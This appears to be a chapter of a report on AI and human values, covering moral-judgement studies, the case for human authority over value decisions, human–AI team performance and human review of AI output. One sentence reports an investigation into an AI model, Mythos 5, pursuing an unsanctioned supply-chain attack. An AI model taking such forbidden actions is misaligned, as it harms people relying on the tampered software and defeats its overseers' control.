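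*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy shouldn't depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child has value even if the child doesn't recognise it. By the same reasoning, low ratings for replies labelled as AI don't show that AI empathy is worthless, and defenders of AI empathy can't conclude from high ratings in their experiments that it is as valuable as a friend's.

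If empathy is judged by its effects, those should include effects that take weeks to appear. AI replies can comfort people at the time, and chatbots have reduced depression in trials, but the two large loneliness experiments of 2026 found no benefit or harm. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, suggests that students who texted each other benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, though the trial didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, better-worded replies won't be enough to make a chatbot as good as a friend, because the user still has nobody to support in return.

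## Applying values and deciding what matters

DigComp 2.2 lists applying human values among the things people do easily and AI systems do not. The phrase can mean several things. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Someone who applies values to the choice might:

- predict which patient most people would choose
- give reasons for the choice that other people find good
- act on their stated principles, even when a relative of the other patient offers the hospital a new wing
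- have the standing to decide for the two patients and answer to them for the result.

Researchers can test how well an AI system predicts opinions, gives reasons or sticks to its principles. No test can measure its standing, meaning its right to make a decision, because standing isn't an ability. For example, a medical student who would choose better than the transplant committee still has no right to overrule it.

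### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), divides a decision into two parts. Prediction estimates what the situation is. Judgement works out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. This is a value judgement, narrower than the practical judgement that open-ended work requires.

When a card payment looks suspicious, a prediction gives the bank the probability of fraud. To decide whether to refuse the payment, the bank also has to weigh the harm of turning away an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief. It would hardly need this comparison if it knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent.

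Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgement. They wrote in 2018 that an AI system could not work out the payoffs people have in mind, except in simple, closed environments. Language models can now at least guess at those payoffs, so the assumption needs evidence.

A medical example shows how the two parts combine. A patient's scan shows a shadow that has probability *p* of being a tumour. Let C1 be the harm from acting needlessly (a biopsy on a healthy patient) and C2 the harm from failing to act (a missed tumour). The right choice is counted as causing no harm in either case.

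1. A biopsy is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1.
2. Doing nothing misses a tumour with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C2.
3. A biopsy is the better choice when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1.
4. Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives *p* × (C1 + C2) > C1, so the patient should have the biopsy when *p* is greater than C1/(C1 + C2).

Two patients with the same scan result can therefore have good reasons to choose differently:

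| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tumour | 5% | 5% |
| How bad a missed tumour is, if a needless biopsy counts as 1 | 50 | 9 |
| Expected cost of a biopsy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of no biopsy | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| Threshold, C1/(C1 + C2) | 1/51, about 2% | 1/10, or 10% |
| Better choice | Biopsy | No biopsy |

The two patients, with thresholds of 2% and 10%, would still choose differently if a test confirmed that their risk was exactly 5%, but a more informative test could lead them to the same choice. If 100 patients each have a 5% risk, a new test might separate them into ten with a 41% risk and 90 with a 1% risk. Both thresholds would then lead to the same choice for every patient. As AI systems get better at reading scans, fewer choices should depend on patients' values, although values will still matter when the risk falls between the thresholds.

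The formula can also reveal values that nobody has stated. If a hospital's software recommends a biopsy whenever the risk is above 5%, that threshold implies that a missed tumour is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, even if the hospital's managers have never discussed that figure.

### Learning people's values from their choices

An AI system might learn how bad people consider each kind of error by observing their choices. If a patient accepts a biopsy when the risk of a tumour is 3% but refuses one when it is 1%, she evidently considers a missed tumour between about 32 and 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy. After observing enough choices, the system could predict what she would decide, which would make judgement another prediction problem.

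In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children they supported, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate, from 60 choices per session, how much weight each participant gave to each fact.

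Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a different order each time so participants would be less likely to recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average. They changed it most often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The models were worse at predicting the choices of people whose answers and apparent reasoning changed most.

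*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found that participants changed their answers 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs of patients. In one such pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger of the study's two experiments gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time.

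People with settled values can still change their answers. If two patients seem about equally deserving, someone might choose between them arbitrarily, picking one on Monday and the other on Thursday. But Keswani and colleagues found that some participants changed more systematically and considered fewer facts in later sessions. They might have worked out what really mattered to them, or they might have got bored. A system that has only their choices can't determine which happened, or whether to follow the earlier or later answers.

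Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them, so an AI system would have nothing to learn beforehand. A patient who has never compared a missed tumour with a needless biopsy may form her view while talking with her doctor, and the way the doctor phrases the question may affect it.

Disagreement between people creates a different problem. MedEthEx, an early AI system, learned from one medical ethicist's ratings of possible responses to medical situations against four duties, including respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, even though ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories.

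Newer systems can learn from thousands of people who disagree, but someone still has to choose how to combine their views, and that choice is a value judgement. Suppose three members of a hospital committee consider a missed tumour 50, 9 and 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If a patient has a 5% chance of having a tumour, the committee would reject a biopsy by majority vote, because two members would want one only above 10%. If the committee instead averaged the three figures, it would get about 23, which justifies a biopsy above about 4%, so the patient would have one.

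### Predicting what people think is right

Delphi, one of the first large attempts to predict moral opinions, was trained on 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated people in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected that its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, when it could only describe what those people thought. A correct prediction that 70% of people will condemn an act doesn't show that the act is wrong.

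Current language models predict agreement better than they predict disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example by not paying for a brother's graduate school. The researchers asked a model about each dilemma once for every human reply, then compared the share of its answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of forum users who did.

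The models came close to the users' judgments when nearly all the users agreed. In the most evenly divided cases, the best single models were off by about 34 percentage points, often because they kept giving the same verdict. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the error to about 30 points. Russo and colleagues note that people probably need advice most in the divided cases, since few people need to ask about cases where nearly everyone agrees.

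The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the forum users' top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the users'. However, this compares one model answering many times with a crowd of different people. One person who answered the same question dozens of times would probably also return to a few values. The narrow range matters more if millions of people take advice from the same model, because their reasons could become more alike, as the metaphors of writers who used GPT-4o did.

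The Moral Machine project asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger language models mostly share the overall human preferences, but express them almost without exception where people are divided. The models also match the views of speakers of some languages much better than those of others.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reported a result more favourable to AI. People from 14 language backgrounds read story summaries in their own language and chose between two morals, and they consistently preferred those written by a language model to those written by people. But the test used only five stories, and whether a moral fitted the story mattered more than whether it came from the reader's culture. The result may show only that the models were good at summing up a story.

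A model can also agree with people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how five models and two groups of people judged a physician who had to decide whether to disclose something. The models' judgments of the physician's character could resemble people's even though the models attributed different motives to him or her. Such a model might agree with people about one case but disagree with them about another where the motive matters more.

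### One dilemma told in different ways

People reasonably expect a moral adviser to give the same answer to the same problem. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether four models do this, using 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They asked the models who was at fault, then changed the text in ways meant to preserve the moral conflict.

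Small edits to a dilemma, such as changing the time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than chance, since the models' verdicts changed 4–13% of the time even when the text was identical. Retelling the dilemma from another point of view, for instance by replacing "I" with "the main person", changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions, for example by requesting the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, with the models giving the same verdict only about 68% of the time.

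People are not perfectly consistent either. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants three times, about a week apart, whether it was right to sacrifice some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of them switched sides. The four models seem at least as consistent as people on repeated questions, especially since they chose among five verdicts while the kidney studies offered two choices. However, the dilemmas were different, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

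Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the retold dilemmas only to models, so it is less clear whether people would do better on them. A reader may also have good reason to treat a first-person account differently, since someone describing their own quarrel may leave things out. The study described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* found faults that are harder to excuse. Models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, and their advice, unlike people's, depended on whether it took the form of a "yes" or a "no".

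By another measure, models are too consistent. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the type of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to applying abstract principles, that models used in six dilemmas. Every model scored above 0.90 for consistency across the dilemmas, where 1 is complete consistency, while people typically score below 0.60. The paper attributes the human variation to sensitivity to context. The kidney studies suggest that some of it is noise, but a model that reasons about a broken promise exactly as it reasons about a stolen medicine may be missing a difference that a person would notice.

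### Giving reasons that people find good

In the 2024 study *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 US adults to compare pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The ten acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a philosophy student, but participants didn't yet know that AI was involved.

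Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than students' answers, though not more compassionate. When asked which answer they agreed with more, the average participant picked GPT-4's about two more times in every ten choices than the student's. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, about 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time, possibly because it was better written.

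The human baseline was easy to beat. The student answers were the best from 68 people on an introductory philosophy course, and they were shorter than GPT-4's on average. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so much of the difference probably came from how well the answers explained that verdict. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

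Later studies used a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. But GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

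Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the older GPT-4 only dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters included 69 business students and 17 ethics experts, among them academics, pastors and a rabbi. On average, the raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two without knowing who wrote which, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

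A second experiment with 642 people tested whether they would want such advice:

| What participants knew | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question. Participants who saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The seven-point difference between labelled and unlabelled advice is stronger evidence that people value advice less because it comes from AI. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 models. People agreed less with judgements they believed an AI had written, whether or not they were right.

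Moral advice can't be independently checked the way a mathematical proof can, so these studies measure whether people find it persuasive and useful. Fluent advice can be both and still be wrong. The expert panel makes this less likely for ordinary newspaper dilemmas, but even the experts read only a short piece of advice and didn't see what happened to anyone who followed it.

### Acting on stated values

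Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By this definition, an AI system could predict people's opinions perfectly, write better advice than Appiah and still be morally incompetent, so researchers have to examine its conduct separately. In October 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published an investigation of why the AI model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software other people rely on.

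Questionnaires can't detect a gap between a model's stated values and its conduct, because they record only what it writes about an act. To detect that gap, researchers have to put the model in a situation where it can take the action, preferably one where doing so would help it reach its goal. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares two kinds of answer instead. In healthcare cases about what people deserve, the models' moral judgements and the consequences they assigned diverged in a way that differed sharply from human judgement.

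People sometimes fail to act on values they have just stated. In experiments that the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1997, participants had to give themselves one of two tasks and leave the other for a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. Most participants said that tossing a coin was the fairest way to decide. Of those who tossed one in private, about 90% got the better task, although a fair coin would have given it to about half.

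The groups were small and the stakes were trivial, so the results don't provide a rate to compare with an AI system's, but they do show that people's stated values can be a poor predictor of how they act. The same failing in an AI system could do more damage, because one model can act for thousands of users at once and a failing in one place is likely to appear elsewhere.

### Two arguments for leaving decisions to people

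People who want to keep value judgements in human hands often appeal to ability:

1. A decision that depends on values should go to whoever will make it best.
2. AI systems make such decisions worse than people do.
3. People should therefore keep these decisions.

The claim that AI does worse is still plausible for cases where people disagree and for agents that have to act on their own, but much less plausible for written advice on everyday dilemmas. Developers can reduce many of the weaknesses. Russo and colleagues brought models' judgements 64% closer to people's just by giving the models a sample of the values people typically mention for each topic.

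The argument also requires a standard for "best". A 5% estimate of tumour risk is good if about five in 100 patients given that estimate have tumours. No similar test can show whether a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Without such a test, it is hard to show that AI systems choose these figures better or worse than people do.

An argument from authority avoids this problem:

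1. Some decisions impose serious costs on people who reasonably disagree about how to weigh the possible outcomes.
2. Being good at weighing outcomes doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for others.
3. That right belongs to the people affected, or to someone answerable to them, whom they can question, overrule or replace.
4. An AI system is not one of the people affected, and they can't hold it to account.
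5. People should therefore keep these decisions, even if an AI system would make them better.

In medicine, a surgeon who knows far more than her patient already needs his consent to operate, even though she may be right that he will regret refusing. A wiser AI system would need his consent too. Its prediction that he will regret refusing is a reason to tell him so, but not to operate against his will. Better AI therefore weakens, and could even reverse, the argument that people should decide what matters because they are better at it, but it doesn't affect the argument that they have the right to decide.

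The hospital using an AI system can answer for the system's decisions, so people need authority over the rule but don't have to decide every case themselves. In the United States, for example, transplant authorities rank patients for donated kidneys by published rules, which they can revise after public comment. People decided how much a year on the waiting list should count, and a computer applies the rules.

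### Biased deciders

A person with authority can still decide unfairly. In the early 1960s, a Seattle treatment centre had far too few dialysis machines for the patients with kidney failure. An anonymous committee, mostly people without medical training, chose who would get one. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the members considered factors including patients' income, education and marital status. Most of the patients they rejected could expect to die. If a machine would have chosen more fairly, it is hard to see why the patients should have preferred the committee.

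The committee's members were human, but they didn't have the kind of authority that the argument requires, because the patients didn't know who they were and couldn't question or replace them. An AI system that learned its values from the committee's choices would not have helped, because it would have learned to prefer the same sort of patient.

The objection is harder to answer when the decision-makers are properly accountable. An elected council can treat a minority unfairly and win the next election because of it. Anyone who accepts the argument from authority therefore needs to add limits, such as rights that no majority can override, and those limits would have to apply to AI systems too.

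The argument also leaves open how much worse human decisions can be before the people affected should hand them over to an AI system. If a committee's choices led to five more deaths a year than a system's would, the patients might well vote for the system. That would be consistent with the argument, provided that they could also vote to take the decision back.

### Authority in name only

Sometimes a person formally makes a decision but has no real influence over it. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a biopsy only when the risk is above 10%, and a doctor approves each recommendation. Patient A has a 5% risk and would want a biopsy at anything above 2%, but she doesn't get one. She had no say in the cut-off, and the doctor may not know that a different one was possible. Whoever set it, perhaps an engineer at the company that sold the software, in effect made the decision.

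A heavy workload can have the same effect. An official who has to approve 120 recommendations in a seven-hour day has three and a half minutes for each. Persuasive advice is a subtler threat. If a model mentions autonomy four times as often as the people consulting it would, they will still make every decision themselves but may give autonomy more weight than they used to.

These cases show that signing a decision doesn't prove the signer had authority over it. They suggest that people should exercise that authority at the point where values enter the decision, and they don't show that AI systems should have it instead. For example, Patient A's doctor could ask her how bad each mistake would be, and the software could then apply a threshold based on her answers instead of the company's threshold.

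Her answer might shift from one day to the next, as people's choices between kidney patients did, but it doesn't have to be precise. If she can say only that missing a tumour would be at least 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, her threshold is below 5%, and she should have the biopsy.

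## When people and AI together do better than either alone

A doctor can ask an AI system for help with a decision that is still hers and her patient's to make. Researchers use two measures of whether such help works. *Augmentation* is the team's performance minus the person's performance alone. *Synergy* is the team's performance minus that of the person or the AI system alone, whichever is better.

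If the person is the better of the two, both subtractions give the same answer. If the AI system is better, a team can improve on the person and still do worse than the AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show the difference. Both used the same interface and AI systems of equal accuracy:

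| Task | Person | AI | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

Augmentation is the right measure when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, because the only alternative is the same person working without AI. Synergy matters more to a company that could let the AI system do the task alone. The GPT-4 consulting experiment and the Swedish screening trial measured only augmentation, since neither tested the AI system by itself.

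### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would do as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI system disagree on 38 questions. Someone who always knew which of them was right would score 94%, missing only the six questions that both got wrong. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would score 75% on average (the 56 questions both got right plus half of the 38), which is worse than the AI system alone. Always siding with the AI system is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%, and scores 80%. The person therefore has to pick the right answer in more than 63% of disagreements to beat the AI system's score.

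A person working with an AI system needs to judge when to trust it as well as how often. Someone who sides with it in 63% of disagreements, but chooses those at random, will be right in only about 53% of disagreements, and the team will score 76%. A person with no clue to which answer is right does best to accept the AI system's answer every time, and so adds nothing.

The task gets harder when the errors overlap. If the person is right on only four of the 20 questions that the AI system misses, a perfect chooser would score 84% instead of 94%. The person and the AI system would disagree on 18 questions, and the person would have to choose correctly on more than 78% of them to beat the AI system.

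### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the review divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, so a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, the combination performed an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

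Synergy depended heavily on who was better at the task. It was 0.46 when people outperformed the AI system and −0.54 when the AI system outperformed people. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI. This fits the hotel reviews, where people were right only 55% of the time and so had little basis for overruling the AI.

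Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising than decision tasks, with synergy of 0.19 compared with −0.27. But only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out zero synergy.

Few of these systems used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a review that updates itself. AI agents search for new experiments with generative AI, read the papers, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages. The results of 26 October 2026 come from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review:

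| | 2024 review | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Plausible range for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The more negative figure shows that generative AI hasn't solved the problem, but it doesn't establish that synergy is getting worse. The two ranges overlap, the tasks differ, and removing eight unusual experiments brings the 2026 figure to −0.20.

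Only 54 of the 451 new experiments tested AI alone, so the rest can't be used to detect synergy. The augmentation figure may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The agents could also have made mistakes, although an AI model from another company checked a sample of 30 papers and found no wrong numbers.

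Results vary widely around the average, and some teams do no better with AI than without it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams check whether the results of social science research could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams in which AI led the work, but no better than teams without AI.

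### Learning when to trust AI

Most participants in these experiments were too new to the AI to know which of its opinions to rely on. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions and no practice. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback on which answers were right.

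Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though both estimates are compatible with zero. When the AI system explained its answers, the gap was wider, with average synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one, so people may need feedback to learn which explanations to trust.

This is a good reason to doubt that the earlier average describes what experienced users can achieve, but it is weak evidence that feedback produces synergy. The 0.30 figure is based on 24 results and could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, though the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues checked the other factors that the 2024 review had recorded.

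Explanations were also associated with greater augmentation in AutoAnalysis. The two findings are compatible, because if explanations lead people to accept more answers from a system more accurate than they are, their accuracy will rise above what they manage alone, but accepting more answers can't raise it above the system's accuracy.

Useful feedback is often unavailable outside experiments. A birdwatcher who learns the right species after each picture may soon notice that an AI system confuses two kinds of warbler. But a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer on a scan, and a judge never finds out whether a defendant he jailed would have come to court. Asking a chatbot doesn't solve this, because its answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback, as Stefan Herzog, who worked on the reanalysis, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is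 an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

### Why one hybrid gained so little

Software can also choose between a person's answer and an AI system's, so that nobody has to judge the AI system's work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. For each question, they took the most common of 20 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the majority answer from members of the public working without AI. The software chose between the two using confidence ratings from both the model and the people.

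On 952 questions, people scored 49.9%, the AI model 68.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's lead over the model is about four questions, which could easily be luck.

People could help only on the 8.9% of questions that they got right and the model got wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. That share would have been nearly 16% if their errors had been independent, but people tended to get the same questions wrong as the model.

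The software also had little basis for deciding when to use the model's answer, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not help predict whether its answer was right. The software used the model's answer at least 93% of the time.

Choosing better between the person and the model would have helped most on the 122 questions where the model was least confident. Perfect choices would have scored 53.3% on them, but the best method scored 41.8%. The two had different strengths in one set of deception questions, where people noticed social manipulation and the model caught technical threats.

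Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. On the same 122 questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right and by five points on those it got wrong, though the five-point gain could be due to chance. People mostly improved by adopting the model's correct answers rather than correcting its mistakes, and automation bias may be part of the reason.

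GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one would have made fewer errors for participants to catch. Specialists might also have caught more of the errors than these participants, who were not experts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI system can make a person less accurate even when its advice is sound. For example, a doctor might start out thinking that a patient is as likely to have a disease as not. A blood test favours the disease by 4 to 1, but the patient's history favours its absence by 6 to 1. Together, they give odds of 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of disease. She then consults an AI system that was given only the blood test result, and it reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the blood test twice, which raises her odds to 16 to 6, or 73%, and changes her diagnosis.

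This mistake is *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model it mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person who perfectly combines her evidence with the AI system's never does worse than either would alone, and she does better than both unless the AI system already has all her evidence. Failures of synergy in the model therefore come from how people combine evidence.

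The model also implies that a more capable AI system can make a person less accurate. This can happen when she ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers, otherwise gives the AI full weight, and already has more than half of its evidence. A stronger system then gives her more evidence to count twice. Some distrust of AI can protect her by reducing the weight she gives the repeated evidence.

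Kong and colleagues applied the model to an existing experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI assistant. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have scored higher than the people it was helping. The researchers estimate that trusting the AI the right amount would have raised people's accuracy by another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with a weaker AI.

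People in this experiment trusted AI too little, while Xu and colleagues' participants seemed to rely on it too much. Both can be true, because someone can accept too few of a system's answers overall and still accept many of its wrong ones. Telling people to trust AI more, or less, would fix only part of the problem. Developers could also train AI systems to supply what their users don't know, which could improve a team's performance without making the system more accurate.

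### Dividing the task

In all these cases, the person and the AI system each work out an answer to the same question, and someone then has to combine the answers. They could instead do different parts of the work. Suppose a report requires finding the right records and then analysing them, and any error in either step ruins it:

| | Finds the records | Analyses them correctly | Whole report correct |
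|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| AI alone | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Person finds, AI analyses | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

If a person and an AI each produced a whole report and their errors were independent, someone who could always pick out a correct report would have one to pick about 80% of the time. Dividing the work between them produces a correct report more often, and nobody has to settle a disagreement.

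The experimental evidence points the same way but is limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a range that easily includes zero. The 2026 results link dividing the work with greater augmentation and synergy. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for how many they tested, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in other ways.

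A division of labour also has to suit the task. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answer them, and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. The model then assembled the final answer. On 20 fact-finding questions, this method produced 11 correct answers, compared with nine for people alone and six for the model alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, it produced one correct answer, compared with six for people and four for the model.

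The method got none of the 17 deception questions right, although the model alone got 14. The model had split the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into parts, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Deciding how to split a problem takes practical judgement, and a bad split can leave out the question that needs answering.

In the Swedish screening trial, AI chose which mammograms a second radiologist would read. This simpler division of labour didn't require anyone to know in advance which kinds of cancer the system would miss. A more detailed division is harder to get right if AI's strengths vary unpredictably from one task to the next, as the jagged frontier suggests, and it may soon need revising.

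### Does synergy shrink as AI improves?

Simple arithmetic suggests that it does. The table continues the earlier example with a person who stays at 70% while the AI system improves:

| AI alone | Perfect chooser | Largest possible gain | Disagreements to get right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 63% |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 79% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 3.5 points | 89% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 98% |

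As an AI system improves, a person can add less to its results and needs better judgement to add anything. The 2024 review also suggests this, since people and AI together did worse than AI alone where AI was already better than people. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory. If people neglect overlap and never get better at using AI, an AI system will do better alone once it is capable enough. Before then, the team does best for a period if the overlap is small, but if the overlap is large, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI system alone.

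In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that also included grandmasters with computer help. Chess programs later became so strong that nearly all games in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, end in draws. A skilled person may still contribute something, but it rarely changes the result.

Felipe Yáñez and colleagues developed a method that combines human and machine decisions according to how confident each side is. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that the combination can outperform either alone, even on tasks where AI is already superior. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from Science of Intelligence, reports that combining doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models gave the most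 accurate results because the two make different mistakes.

In both cases, the researchers used a formula to combine separate human and AI judgements instead of leaving a person to weigh the AI system's advice. Dawes had found that people are better at gathering evidence than at combining it, and this may apply to advice from AI too. But a formula doesn't guarantee better results, as Xu and colleagues found with their hybrid. The people and the AI system need to make different errors, and their confidence ratings need to reflect how likely they are to be right.

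How quickly synergy shrinks will also depend on what people know that AI systems don't. A doctor who has examined a patient has evidence that even a better model will lack unless someone records it and passes it on. Even a small gain in accuracy can be valuable when errors are serious. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.7%, for example, removes 70% of the mistakes.

The reviews also leave out work that people can't do alone, because there is no human score to subtract.

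## What this means for checking AI outputs

Organisations that use AI for serious work usually have a person check its output. This made obvious sense when the person was better at the task than the system. On many tasks, that is no longer true, so a hospital may ask a radiologist to check a system that misses fewer cancers than she does.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than doing the task, as with a formal proof. When it isn't, the radiologist can read the scan herself and compare answers, but this takes as long as working without AI, and her answer is less reliable than the system's. She can instead judge whether the system's answer looks right, but wrong answers from AI systems often look right too.

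Academic reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that this no longer works because anyone can now produce competent academic prose on demand. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a language model choose the relevant papers and write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could spot its flaws, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

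### Four reasons for a human check

Suppose a council uses an AI system to recommend which households should get emergency grants, and an officer reviews each recommendation. She might do four different things:

- notice that the system has read a monthly wage as a weekly one, which is catching an error
- know that the applicant lost his job yesterday, which is supplying a missing fact
- decide that childcare should count as an essential cost, which is setting values
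- sign the letter and answer any complaint, which is taking responsibility.

Each purpose requires something different of her:

| Purpose | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | The ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and time to do it |
| Supplying missing facts | Information the system lacked, and knowledge of what it was given |
| Setting values | Authority from the people affected, and an understanding of what each option would do to them |
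| Taking responsibility | The power to change or stop the decision, and a duty to explain it |

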